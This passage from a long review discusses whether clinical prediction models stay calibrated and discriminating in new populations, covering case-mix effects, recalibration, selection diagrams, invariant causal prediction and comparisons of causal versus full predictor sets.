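The 16 diagnostic validations may also have used populations more similar to the original ones, which would have made their AUCs vary less whatever the direction of prediction. Wessler and colleagues graded how closely each new population resembled the original one. The median relative change in AUC was −3.7% for closely related populations and −17.2% for distantly related ones. Van Amsterdam concedes that treating all diagnostic models as anticausal and all prognostic ones as causal may be too crude.

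The data could not show whether prognostic models keep their calibration, which is the other half of the forecast. Only 53% of the validations that Wessler and colleagues analysed reported any measure of calibration. The most common measure was the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value but not the size of the calibration error. Van Amsterdam also cites simulated dementia results, described in the next section, as support for the claim that prognostic models keep their calibration.

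Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) measured calibration directly in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, the study of 104 models mentioned at the start. To separate a change in case-mix from a fault in the model, they calculated a model-based AUC, which is the AUC a model would have in the new data if all its predicted risks were correct there.

The model-based AUC is calculated from pairs of patients. If two patients have risks of 30% and 10%, the chance that only the first has the outcome is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that only the second does is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When exactly one of them has the outcome, the model therefore ranks them correctly 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% of the time. The AUC is the average of these percentages over all pairs, with more weight for pairs that are more likely to differ in outcome. The calculation doesn't use observed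 outcomes, so developers can forecast the AUC in a hospital that can supply patients' predictor values but not their outcomes, provided they expect the model to stay calibrated there.

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the median AUC, from 0.76 to 0.64, to the narrower case-mix of the clinical trials. Van Calster and colleagues attribute a third of it to case-mix when they summarise the same study. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related conditions), case-mix explained nearly all of the fall in the median AUC, from 0.76 in development to 0.70 in the trials, as the model-based AUC was 0.71.

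Calibration did not hold, although it should have if case-mix had been the only change. The median calibration slope was 0.64, and the average error in predicted risk was about half the outcome's frequency. Slopes were closer to 1 in trials whose patients resembled those in the development data (median 0.77) than in less similar trials (0.59). Overfitting in the original study can also produce a slope below 1, and a causal graph of the populations would not reveal it, so these figures do not show how much of the error came from shifts in omitted causes.

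Other studies also suggest that omitted causes shift often. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that predicted kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals. The models were trained on admissions from 2003 and followed until 2012. Their AUC stayed at about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated risk as the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. EuroSCORE showed the same pattern in heart surgery. Both cases resemble the last row of the table, in which care improves for everyone. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination. Van Amsterdam's forecast implies the opposite for prognostic models if only the predictors shift.

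*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports a similar result for patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Its method improved average calibration in new groups of patients but hardly changed discrimination. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to a correction for concept shift, which in these groups may reflect different standards of care and unobserved prognostic factors.

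### The sufficient-cause critique

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) argue in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* that omitted causes will usually differ between populations, so a marker's predictive values, sensitivity and specificity are all unlikely to stay constant. They use the sufficient-component-cause model, a standard framework in epidemiology in which a disease occurs when every component of at least one sufficient set of causes is present.

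In their example, the marker T is the APOE ε4 variant and the outcome is Alzheimer's disease. Some carriers never get the disease, so there must be further causes, U, that everyone needs in order to develop it. Some people without the variant do get the disease, so there must also be alternative causes, V, which can take the variant's place. The disease occurs if a person has

(T or V) and U

If the three causes are independent, carriers have a risk of P(U) and non-carriers have a risk of P(U) · P(V). In the source population, 25% of people have T, 30% have U and 15% have V, so the risks are 30% for carriers and 4.5% for non-carriers, and 10.9% of people get the disease. In the target population, 30% have T, 40% have U and 20% have V, so the risks rise to 40% and 8%, and 17.6% of people get the disease. Sensitivity falls from 0.690 to 0.682, and specificity from 0.804 to 0.782.

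Suppose an analyst knows only that the disease affects 17.6% of people in the target. The analyst could keep the original risks, which amounts to assuming that U and V have not changed. Alternatively, the analyst could keep the sensitivity and specificity and apply Bayes' rule. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that the common practice of adjusting a logistic model's intercept for outcome frequency is equivalent to this second method, because

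log odds of disease given the marker = log odds of disease + log( P(marker | disease) / P(marker | no disease) )

and the adjustment changes only the first term on the right. Anyone who adjusts the intercept of a prognostic model in this way therefore relies on an assumption that is natural for diagnostic models.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a third method, which assumes that the odds of all three causes changed by the same factor, x. The analyst works out the frequencies of T, U and V from the source data, multiplies the odds of each by x, and finds the value of x that gives the target's disease frequency:

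P(U) · [P(T) + P(V) − P(T) · P(V)] = 0.176

There is always exactly one solution, here 1.44. It raises the frequencies of T, U and V to 32.4%, 38.2% and 20.3%.

| | Risk for carriers | Risk for non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Source population | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Target population (true) | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Method 1: keep the source risks | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Method 2: keep sensitivity and specificity | 42.9% | 7.6% |
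| Method 3: proportional odds | 38.2% | 7.7% |

The proportional-odds method comes closest, but the example favours it because the true odds of the three causes rose by roughly similar factors (1.29, 1.56 and 1.42). Sadatsafavi and colleagues also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns of change and found that no method was always best. Keeping the source risks was exactly right when only the marker's frequency changed, while keeping sensitivity and specificity was never exactly right. The proportional-odds method was better than the other two when all three causes changed together.

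They suggest proportional odds for a marker such as diagnosed high blood pressure, because poverty and poor access to care can make both the marker and the other causes of heart disease more common. They advise against it for a rare inherited mutation that is equally common everywhere, because T would stay constant while U and V changed.

The result also depends on the assumed structure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues mention an equally simple alternative, (T and V) or U, that also fits the source data. Applying the proportional-odds method to this structure gives a risk of 39.6% for carriers and 6.6% for non-carriers. The analyst cannot tell from the marker and the outcome alone which structure is right.

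The critique is compatible with van Amsterdam's proofs. Requiring U and V to stay constant is a version of the condition that omitted causes must not shift, and a selection diagram would show a change in either as a shift node pointing to the outcome. The disagreement is about how often the condition holds. Sadatsafavi and colleagues question whether it is plausible even for QRISK3, a British cardiovascular model with up to 22 predictors, because environmental exposures, lifestyles and preventive care vary so much between countries. The calibration slopes from Gulati and colleagues suggest that these doubts are reasonable. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend causal graphs when developers know how the predictors and the outcome are related, and their own framework when only general information, such as disease frequency, is available.

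For diagnostic tests, the disease causes the result. Correspondingly, a test is positive if a person has U along with the disease D, V or both. Sensitivity and specificity are constant if U and V, which now describe the test rather than the disease, stay the same. Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider this a strong requirement too, and think it could explain why sensitivity and specificity vary in practice.

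### Whether to recalibrate by default

The usual advice for a model that is miscalibrated in a new population is to recalibrate it. Gulati and colleagues found that adjusting the intercept reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%, and that adjusting the slope as well reduced it by 93%. They also compared each model with treating everyone and treating no one, at treatment thresholds from half to twice the outcome's frequency. Of the original models, 91% did worse than the better of these two policies at one or more thresholds in that range. The share fell to 73% after adjusting the intercept and to 53% after adjusting both the intercept and slope. The researchers updated each model with outcomes from the same trial they tested it on, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

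In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model before asking why it is miscalibrated. In their main example, hospital A develops a model of cancer recurrence after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated because its pathologists assess tumours differently, and recalibrates it. If hospital A's way of assessing tumours is more typical, most other hospitals would do better with the original model. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's methods, the original model will soon be better there too. If both approaches are common, each hospital needs the version that matches its own approach.

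Finding the cause can also produce knowledge that applies elsewhere. One model of prostate cancer risk was built on data from a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history. Ordinary clinical records may mention family history only if it is notable, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. Family history therefore predicts cancer more strongly in clinical records than in research data, and developers can adjust for this in any hospital without collecting new outcomes.

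Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept. The researchers traced the problem to age. The models came from a younger group of patients, and the relation of dementia to body mass index and cholesterol varies with age.

Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration itself, and they accept that finding every cause may be impossible with the available time and data, but they consider it impractical to check models separately at every site. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model at each one would take as many studies. Van Calster and colleagues, who recommend a local validation before a hospital starts using a model, cite rules of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, which a small unit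 might need years to collect.

The case for local validation is that nobody can list every difference between hospitals in advance. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good results in dozens of places would not guarantee good results in the next one, and that developers should keep monitoring models because populations and care change. *From bedside to bench* also argues that no tool is ever fully validated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test AI models at each clinical site before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

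The two positions can be combined, because a local validation can show a hospital that its predicted risks are wrong and a selection diagram can narrow down the reasons. If a prognostic model's AUC falls to about its model-based value and the predicted risks are still right, the model needs no correction. Van Amsterdam makes a similar point, and adds that a model that includes effects of the outcome will probably need recalibration in every new setting. If the AUC holds but the model overestimates everyone's risk, developers should check whether treatment is better, the disease is rarer or staff record the outcome differently in the new population. As explained earlier, a new intercept is the right response to the first two but not the third.

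Recalibration can also go wrong because doctors act on the model. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients effectively, some of the predicted events will not happen, and the predictions will look too high. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for certain patients, and doctors respond with a drug that halves it. Only 10% of these patients have the event, so an automatic update would lower the predicted risk to 10%. If doctors then stopped prescribing the drug, their patients' risk would return to 20%.

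A hospital can avoid this problem in its first local test by running the model without showing anyone the predictions. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this silent testing after checking a model on past records and before using it at the bedside. Once doctors can see the predictions, the hospital needs to record which patients they treated because of a prediction.

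## Trials of the method on clinical prediction models

Researchers can test a forecast from a causal graph only if they have a second population and some knowledge of how it differs from the first. They seldom have that knowledge for real hospitals, so several trials have used simulated patients, for whom the researchers know the graph because they wrote the equations that generated the data. These trials can show whether the reasoning works when the graph is correct, but not how often developers draw a correct graph.

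### Choosing predictors from the graph

Piccininni and colleagues argued for predicting Alzheimer's disease from its causes, using APOE ε4 and tau as examples, but did not simulate either. Their argument implies that if high tau is more common in a new population, a model based on tau will probably underestimate risk there, which gives developers a warning sign to look for. They conceded that the tau example is simplified, because some causes of the disease may also affect tau directly and doctors partly define the disease by its effects.

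Their simulations compared ways of choosing predictors within one population. Each dataset had 25 variables, and each variable had a 10% chance of an arrow to each later one. The researchers picked one variable at random as a yes-or-no outcome and fitted eight models to predict it. They measured calibration error as the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency, so an error of 0.019 means predictions were off by about 1.9 percentage points on average. The table shows four of the models.

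| Model | Average number of predictors | Average calibration error | Datasets where the Markov blanket model did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Markov blanket | 4.0 | 0.0188 | – |
| Logistic, all variables | 24 | 0.0196 | 57% |
| Logistic, parents only | 1.2 | 0.0222 | 92% |
| Random forest, all variables | 24 | 0.0413 | 98% |

The Markov blanket model was about as well calibrated as the model with all 24 variables and used a sixth of them. Its advantage over the model with only the outcome's parents is harder to interpret. The researchers generated the outcome from a logistic equation in its parents, so a logistic model with only the parents has the right form, and its true calibration error should be close to zero. Its measured error of 0.022 is probably mostly chance, because each check used only 1,000 people. Chance errors are smaller for models whose predictions are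 nearer to 0% or 100%, which may explain the Markov blanket model's advantage. Adding the outcome's effects should mainly improve discrimination, which the researchers did not measure.

Developers without a graph may not find the Markov blanket by standard methods. Lasso regression, which drops weak predictors automatically, was run in ten rounds of cross-validation on each dataset. It selected exactly the Markov blanket in at least one round for only 15% of the datasets.

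D-separation shows when a Markov blanket would transport to a new population. If the developers have recorded every variable in the graph, the blanket separates the outcome from every shift node except those that point to the outcome or to one of the outcome's direct effects.

Without this check, choosing a Markov blanket does not protect a model against shifts. In *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance*, Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to predict death in hospital, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on patients from 2017–2019. A causal selection method, which Ploddi and colleagues describe as choosing the Markov blanket or the outcome's parents and children, generally kept fewer predictors than the alternatives. It improved calibration in the later period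 only for long stays, one of the four tasks. An algorithm that looks for the blanket in data from one period has no information about which processes will change later.

### A dementia model in four changed populations

Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) moved models between populations in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They used data on 1,737 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which recruits people aged 55 to 90 at more than 50 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of these, 1,214 (70%) had cognitive impairment; 872 had mild cognitive impairment and the rest had Alzheimer's disease.

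Their graph, with the 13 added arrows described earlier, contained the outcome and 16 predictors. They fitted a structural equation model to it, which estimates the strength of each arrow from the data. They used these equations to generate artificial patients, 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing in the same population. They then generated 10,000 patients for each of four changed populations:

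- the mean age fell from 73 to 35;
- the mean age fell from 73 to 65;
- the share of APOE ε4 carriers fell from 47% to 5%;
- tau followed a different equation, which raised its average level and made it depend more on age, the gene variant and high blood pressure.

The researchers compared four sets of predictors. The first contained the eight direct causes of cognitive impairment in the graph: age, sex, education, the gene variant, body mass index, past cardiovascular events, and the levels of the proteins tau and amyloid-β in the fluid around the brain. The second contained the five direct effects of cognitive impairment, which were three brain volumes, a scan of the brain's glucose use, and the Mini-Mental State Exam, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. The third contained all 16 predictors, and the fourth only age, sex and the gene variant. They fitted four types of model to each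 set and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times.

For logistic regression, calibration changed as expected from the theory. When the mean age fell to 35, the calibration error rose by 0.009 for the model with causes, 0.300 for the model with effects, and 0.031 for the model with all predictors. The increase of 0.300 means the predicted risks were off by another 30 percentage points on average. When the tau equation changed, the error rose by 0.014 for the model with all predictors and did not rise for the model with causes. The difference between the models with causes and effects was smallest, at 0.008, when the gene variant became rarer.

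The AUC showed no consistent pattern. For the model with effects, it fell by 0.02 when the mean age fell to 35, but rose by 0.03 both when the mean age fell to 65 and when the tau equation changed. For the model with causes, it hardly changed. The model with all predictors had an AUC of 0.75 in the original population and ranked patients better than the model with causes in every population.

Random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, changed in calibration in the new populations even when they used only causes as predictors. They were also less well calibrated than logistic regression before any shift, possibly because the artificial data followed linear equations. For a tuned random forest and the new tau equation, the median loss of calibration was 0.019 with effects as predictors and 0.032 with causes, although the ranges over repeated runs overlapped.

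All the models in this trial are diagnostic, although van Amsterdam cites the results as evidence about prognostic ones.

### What the dementia trial can show

Fehr and colleagues generated the artificial patients from their own graph so that the graph would be correct by construction and mistakes in it could not affect the comparison of models. The trial therefore tests whether the reasoning from a graph to a choice of predictors holds up with limited data and estimated arrow strengths, but it cannot test whether the graph describes dementia.

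Some of the arrows are questionable. The researchers assumed that brain volumes are effects of cognitive impairment, but shrinkage of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories, could also be a cause. The volume inside the skull is largely fixed by adulthood, so it is very unlikely to be an effect. Tau is a cause in this graph, but Piccininni and colleagues treated it as an effect. Both may be right, because the outcome in their study was the disease process in the brain, while the outcome here was its symptoms. Developers who defined the outcome differently would therefore have to sort the same predictors into causes and effects again.

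The fitted equations also produced implausible people. The estimated direct effect of age on cognitive impairment was −0.13, so older people had a lower predicted risk than younger people with the same other characteristics. Lowering the mean age from 73 to 35 therefore reduced the frequency of impairment only from 70% to 68%. It also raised the share of people with a history of alcohol abuse from 1.5% to 46.5%. Fehr and colleagues attribute the wrong sign to ADNI's narrow age range, which included nobody under 55. Recruitment may also have contributed. ADNI enrolled people because they had impairment or because they were healthy controls, so the outcome affected who entered the data, but the graph has no sampling node.

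These figures also help to explain why the model with effects failed so badly. When the mean age fell to 35, the average score on the 30-point test rose from 27.3 to 29.6. Among the real participants, the median score was 29 for people without impairment and 27 for people with it. A two-point drop in the frequency of impairment could not raise the average this much, so age must have affected the score by another route:

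S → age → test score ← cognitive impairment

A model given the high scores but not the ages would predict little impairment in this population, although 68% of its members are impaired. Adding age to the model blocks the path, so much of the 0.300 error probably came from leaving out age rather than from using effects as predictors.

The d-separation test also implies that the model with all predictors should have stayed calibrated, which Fehr and colleagues do not point out. All four shifts enter the graph at age, the gene variant or tau, which are recorded causes of the outcome. No shift node points to the outcome or to any of its effects, and the graph has no hidden variables, so the 16 predictors together form a stable set. The errors of 0.031 and 0.014 must therefore have come from fitting the model. Likely reasons are that the model had to extrapolate to ages far below those in the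 training data and that a logistic equation did not match the artificial data exactly.

The trial therefore does not show that adding effects to a model of causes makes it less stable. A fairer test would include a shift that acts directly on an effect, such as a new scanner that measures brain volumes differently. The model with only causes should then stay calibrated, while the model with all predictors should not. On real data, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that models using all available features were more accurate in new populations than models restricted to likely causes.

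The researchers used the same equation for cognitive impairment in all four populations, so they also did not test the shift in unrecorded causes that Sadatsafavi and colleagues expect to be common. If the equation had differed between populations, the model with causes would have been miscalibrated too.

Models with only age, sex and the gene variant had a reported AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, which is hard to explain. Among the real participants, 55% of those with impairment and 29% of those without it carried the variant, so the variant alone gives an AUC of 0.63. In the simulation, making the variant rarer lowered the frequency of impairment from 70% to 63%, so the variant did affect the outcome there.

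Developers can test their own models the same way. They would fit equations to their source data, change only the equations of variables with shift nodes, and measure how much performance each candidate model loses. The results would depend on how far they changed the equations. Fehr and colleagues chose the new tau equation arbitrarily and changed one variable at a time, whereas real populations usually differ in several ways at once.

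### A network built from two groups of patients

*Towards a Transportable Causal Network Model Based on Observational Healthcare Data* (Bernasconi, Zanga and colleagues, 2023) used a graph to combine non-overlapping datasets from real patients. The goal was to predict cardiovascular disease in women who had survived breast cancer diagnosed before the age of 40. Some cancer treatments damage the heart, and doctors have no risk model made for these patients.

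One dataset came from Italian cancer registries linked to hospital records. It recorded which women later developed cardiovascular disease, but not tumour details such as size or grade. The other, from a specialist cancer centre in Milan, described the tumours in detail but had no follow-up on heart disease. The centre's patients were also more seriously ill. For example, 30% had treatment before surgery, compared with 23% of the registry patients.

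Nobody's record included both tumour details and later heart disease, so an ordinary model could not have learned how the two are related. The graph provides the link, because it assumes that doctors choose treatments according to the tumour and that the treatments affect the heart:

tumour → treatment → cardiovascular disease

The researchers added a node for the dataset each woman came from, which serves as a shift node, and arrows to show why values were missing. They started with a graph based on clinical knowledge, then used an algorithm to add arrows that improved the fit to the data. Some of the new arrows ran from the dataset node to treatments, so the shift node's connections were based partly on the data. The researchers attributed these arrows to the specialist centre having more severe cases.

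The network had an AUC of 0.83 with the arrows from clinical knowledge and 0.88 after the algorithm added more. Four standard machine-learning methods scored between 0.36 and 0.74. Bernasconi and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the standard methods could use only the roughly 800 registry patients with complete records. About 3% of the registry patients had a cardiovascular event, so those methods probably learned from only about two dozen cases. An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the data were too sparse for that method, not that it needed a causal graph.

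The researchers called the network "transportable", but they had not yet tested it in a new population. In *From Real-World Data to Causally Interpretable Models*, Bernasconi, Zanga and colleagues (2024) tested a later version on 413 women from the same registries. The AUC was again 0.88, and the quarter of women with the highest predicted risk included 81% of those who developed cardiovascular disease. At a frequency of about 3%, only about a dozen women in the test group would have developed the disease, so a few different outcomes would change these figures a lot. The researchers had begun to validate the network in six other areas of Italy and planned to extend this to four more European countries.

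The graph also assumes that the developers have measured all common causes of the variables. Bernasconi and colleagues accept that this is unlikely, because they had no data on smoking, income or genes for the registry patients. If smoking affects both heart disease and which treatments a woman receives, and smoking rates differ between regions, the network would have the same problem as the aspirin model.

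### Medical images

There is more work on medical images, but it uses graphs differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies that combined causal reasoning with methods for moving models between scanners, hospitals or patient groups. The studies covered tasks such as classifying images, outlining organs or tumours, and detecting anomalies.

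A network that works from medical images has to learn variables such as the appearance of a lesion or the style of the scanner, because the images don't come with these recorded separately. Researchers then try to make the network use only the variables whose relation to the diagnosis is the same in every hospital. Abdelsamea and colleagues conclude that nobody has adequately checked whether these networks find causal factors or only associations that happen to be stable in the data. Researchers usually evaluate the networks by accuracy, AUC or overlap with a doctor's outline of an organ, and a network can score well on all of these without learning the causal structure.

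Many of the methods also assume that the outcome is independent of the scanner, hospital or protocol once the image features are known. In selection diagram terms, they assume that the image features are a stable predictor set. This is hard to defend for diagnosis, because the disease usually causes the features and its frequency varies between hospitals. Abdelsamea and colleagues also warn that forcing a network to ignore every difference between hospitals may suppress real differences between patient groups that matter for diagnosis.

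### How many methods exist, and who uses them

Ploddi and colleagues searched four databases up to August 2023 for methods that developers can apply while building a clinical prediction model to help it work in new populations. They found 1,761 articles and kept 18. They left out models for images and free text, and methods that adjust a finished model, such as recalibration. The count is probably too low, since their search missed one of the five relevant papers they already knew about. It also excludes later work, such as the worst-case calculation by Jalaldoust and colleagues.

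The table groups the methods by what developers need in order to use them.

| Method | Data needed from the target | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on several different populations, or combine models from each | None | None |
| Importance weighting | Predictor values | None |
| Check the model on source patients who most resemble the target's | Predictor values | None |
| Compare how predictors are measured | Details of measurement | None |
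| Selection diagram, graph surgery, removing shortcuts | None | A graph and the processes that may differ |
| Use the parents or the Markov blanket | None | The part of the graph around the outcome |
| Counterfactual versions of predictors | Data to adjust for shared causes | A graph |

Methods that need no causal knowledge also have limits. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study in which Reps and colleagues trained a model on each of five US healthcare databases and combined the models, leaving out one database at a time for testing. The combined models ranked patients better in the held-out database but were still poorly calibrated there. In Gao and colleagues' study of sepsis models, importance weighting consistently improved the AUC but not calibration.

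Ploddi and colleagues classified most of the causal methods as not tailored to a particular target population in their 2024 preprint, but as transportable to a specific one in the 2026 journal version. Either description can be right, depending on which differences the analyst marks with shift nodes. Marking only the known differences between two hospitals produces a model for the second hospital, while marking everything that tends to vary produces a model for many hospitals, usually with fewer predictors.

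According to Ploddi and colleagues, developers rarely use causal methods. They suggest that many developers do not know about them, and note that the methods rely on strong assumptions about the graph. Their review did not measure use directly, but its criteria included papers that applied such methods to build a model, and it found few. By comparison, researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, and published at least 731 studies of COVID-19 models in the first 12 months of the pandemic. Ploddi and colleagues think it is most important for researchers to compare the methods on simulated and real datasets with various kinds of shift.

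Reporting rules do not require a graph either. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) contains a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, replacing the 2015 version. Collins, Moons and colleagues note that for some machine-learning models it is unclear even which predictors are used. Researchers following the checklist explain how they chose their initial predictors, for example from the literature, from earlier models or by taking everything available, and define how and when they measured each one. They can do both without considering which predictors might behave differently in another hospital.

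## Do stable predictors do better on real data?

Few developers have a selection diagram, but some have data from several hospitals and can look for stable predictors by comparing the hospitals. On real data, models restricted to predictors found this way, or to predictors chosen from causal knowledge, have usually not beaten an ordinary model that uses every available predictor.

### Finding stable predictors by comparing populations

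In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a method called invariant causal prediction, which needs no graph. It works as follows:

1. For every subset of the predictors, fit a model of the outcome to the data from all populations together.
2. Test whether the relation between that subset and the outcome is the same in every population, and discard the subset if it detectably differs. In the linear version, the same coefficients must fit everywhere and the prediction errors must have the same distribution.
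3. Report the predictors that all the surviving subsets share.

Suppose two hospitals record smoking, aspirin use and chest pain, which gives eight possible subsets of predictors. As before, the hospitals have opposite prescribing habits, but now one also has more smokers. With enough patients, the method discards five subsets and keeps smoking alone, smoking with aspirin, and all three predictors together. Smoking is the only predictor in all three remaining subsets and the only one that causes lung cancer.

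The method is designed to find causes. If each test wrongly discards a subset 5% of the time, the set of direct causes is kept 95% of the time. When it is kept, any predictor that appears in every remaining subset is a direct cause. For prediction, a better choice is the most accurate remaining subset, which here contains all three predictors.

The method assumes that the process producing the outcome is the same in every population and that no unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and the predictors. If nobody had recorded smoking in this example, no subset of the predictors would be stable.

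The test is weak when the populations are few or similar. If the two hospitals had equally many smokers, the empty set would pass too, and the method would return nothing. If they also had the same prescribing habits, all eight subsets would pass, including the unstable ones.

Small samples cause the same problem. In the earlier example with equal numbers of smokers, the cancer risk was 47% in one hospital and 53% in the other for patients with chest pain, and 12% and 9% for patients without it. With 500 patients per hospital, a standard test would miss these differences about 70% of the time and keep chest pain as a stable predictor. Developers would need about 1,800 patients per hospital to detect them 80% of the time, even though the hospitals' prescribing habits are exact opposites. Weak tests may also explain why the automatic pruning method that Subbaswamy and colleagues tried kept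 every predictor in 70% of their simulations.

A subset of predictors can also pass the test because the training hospitals happen to share a process that differs in the target. If they all use the same laboratory, its results will pass the test, but they may be unstable in a hospital that uses a different laboratory.

The number of subsets doubles with each added predictor, so later methods add a penalty during training instead of searching through them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) transforms the predictors so that the same final classifier is best in every training population. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises a model when its error varies between training populations.

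Another approach uses calibration. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider a model f that is calibrated in every population e:

P(Y=1 | f(X) = r, e) = r

The right-hand side does not depend on e, so once the model's score is known, the population gives no further information about the outcome, which makes the score itself a stable predictor. In a simplified setting, a model calibrated in enough sufficiently different populations provably does not rely on predictors whose relation to the outcome varies between populations. Developers can check calibration in each hospital without a graph, but the test is again weak if they have only two similar hospitals. A model can also pass without being useful. For example, predicting a 20% risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated in both of the original lung cancer hospitals.

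### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested causal predictors on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they trained models on some populations and tested them on another. They compared three sets of predictors:

- **Causal:** predictors that almost certainly affect the outcome, where the reverse is hard to argue.
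- **Arguably causal:** all of the above, plus predictors that plausibly affect the outcome or that may both affect it and be affected by it.
- **All:** every predictor in the dataset.

They sorted the predictors using published research, government sources and advice from an intensive care doctor. For diabetes, the causal set contained sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were effects of diabetes.

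Models with all predictors had the best accuracy in both the training and the new populations in all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal set were more accurate than models with the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models with the causal set did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

Using the causal set did not reduce the drop in accuracy between populations either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for models with all predictors than for those with the causal set. The reverse happened only when predicting death in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks where some predictors were clearly effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new population.

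The health tasks followed the same pattern, but they were a poor test of transport between hospitals. Some of the causal models had few predictors, as the table shows.

| Task | All predictors | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Readmission to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
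| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The causal model for death in hospital used only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so it had no information about how ill the patient was. The populations in this task were patients with different types of insurance, all from one hospital in Boston. The populations were racial groups in the diabetes task and weight groups in the blood pressure task. Differences in prescribing, equipment and record-keeping, which make many clinical predictors unstable, were probably small in these comparisons.

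Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on the six tasks where it was feasible. In four, it rejected every subset of predictors. In a fifth, the subsets it accepted had no predictor in common, so it chose none. In the sixth, predicting unemployment, it chose two predictors, one of which was whether the person had worked in the previous week, an effect of unemployment. The income task had 121,154 people available for this test, and with samples that large a test can reject a subset over differences too small to matter for prediction. A developer's sample can therefore be too small to detect an unstable predictor or so large that the test rejects every subset.

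IRM, REx and three related methods also failed to beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal set in any of the eight tasks where they could be run. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of predictors in each of 14 tasks, and a subset clearly beat the full set in only one task. That task was to predict whether a pupil in a new school would answer a question correctly, and leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy. The mix of skills tested differed a lot between schools, but the skill tested almost certainly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right.

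### Why models with every predictor did better

These results do not contradict the theorem behind the d-separation test, as Nastl and Hardt themselves say. The theorem is mathematical, and its conclusion holds whenever the diagram is correct. Its practical value depends on whether real populations differ enough for unstable predictors to hurt performance, and on whether analysts can tell which predictors are stable.

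The 16 tasks tested the second claim only crudely, because nobody drew a selection diagram or asked where the shifts entered. The argument for using the outcome's direct causes holds only if all of them are recorded, not just a few well-established ones. If Medicare patients are sicker than others when they enter intensive care, for example, the five causal predictors of death are unstable.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind the full ones. Many predictors labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome had changed most between populations, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, and age for predicting public health insurance. Either the labels were wrong or these predictors and the outcome had unrecorded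 common causes. Many non-causal predictors had a relation to the outcome that hardly changed, so the full models gained reliable information from them.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal predictor, r is a group of other predictors, and s sets how r relates to the outcome. They trained models with s = 1. The model with all predictors did better when s was also 1 in the test data, and the model with only x did better when s was −1.

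Suppose x and r are independent, the noise has a variance of 1, and r contributes variance B to y in training. The x-only model then has a mean squared error of 1 + s²B, and the full model has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²B. The full model is better when s is above 0.5, so dropping r helps only if the relation between r and y loses more than half its strength. In the simulation, the relation reversed completely. Aspirin's relation to the outcome can reverse in this way when prescribing habits do, but a typical predictor's probably won't. The simulation also shows less about causes than it seems to, because r is in the equation for y and would therefore count as a cause of y in a causal graph.

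Stability protects calibration, but Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy. If a patient's true risk rises from 10% to 30% in a new population, a model that still predicts 10% is badly calibrated, but "no disease" is still the best guess for that patient. The comparison could therefore miss much of the harm that unstable predictors do when a model's users need risks.

#### Unrecorded causes that vary

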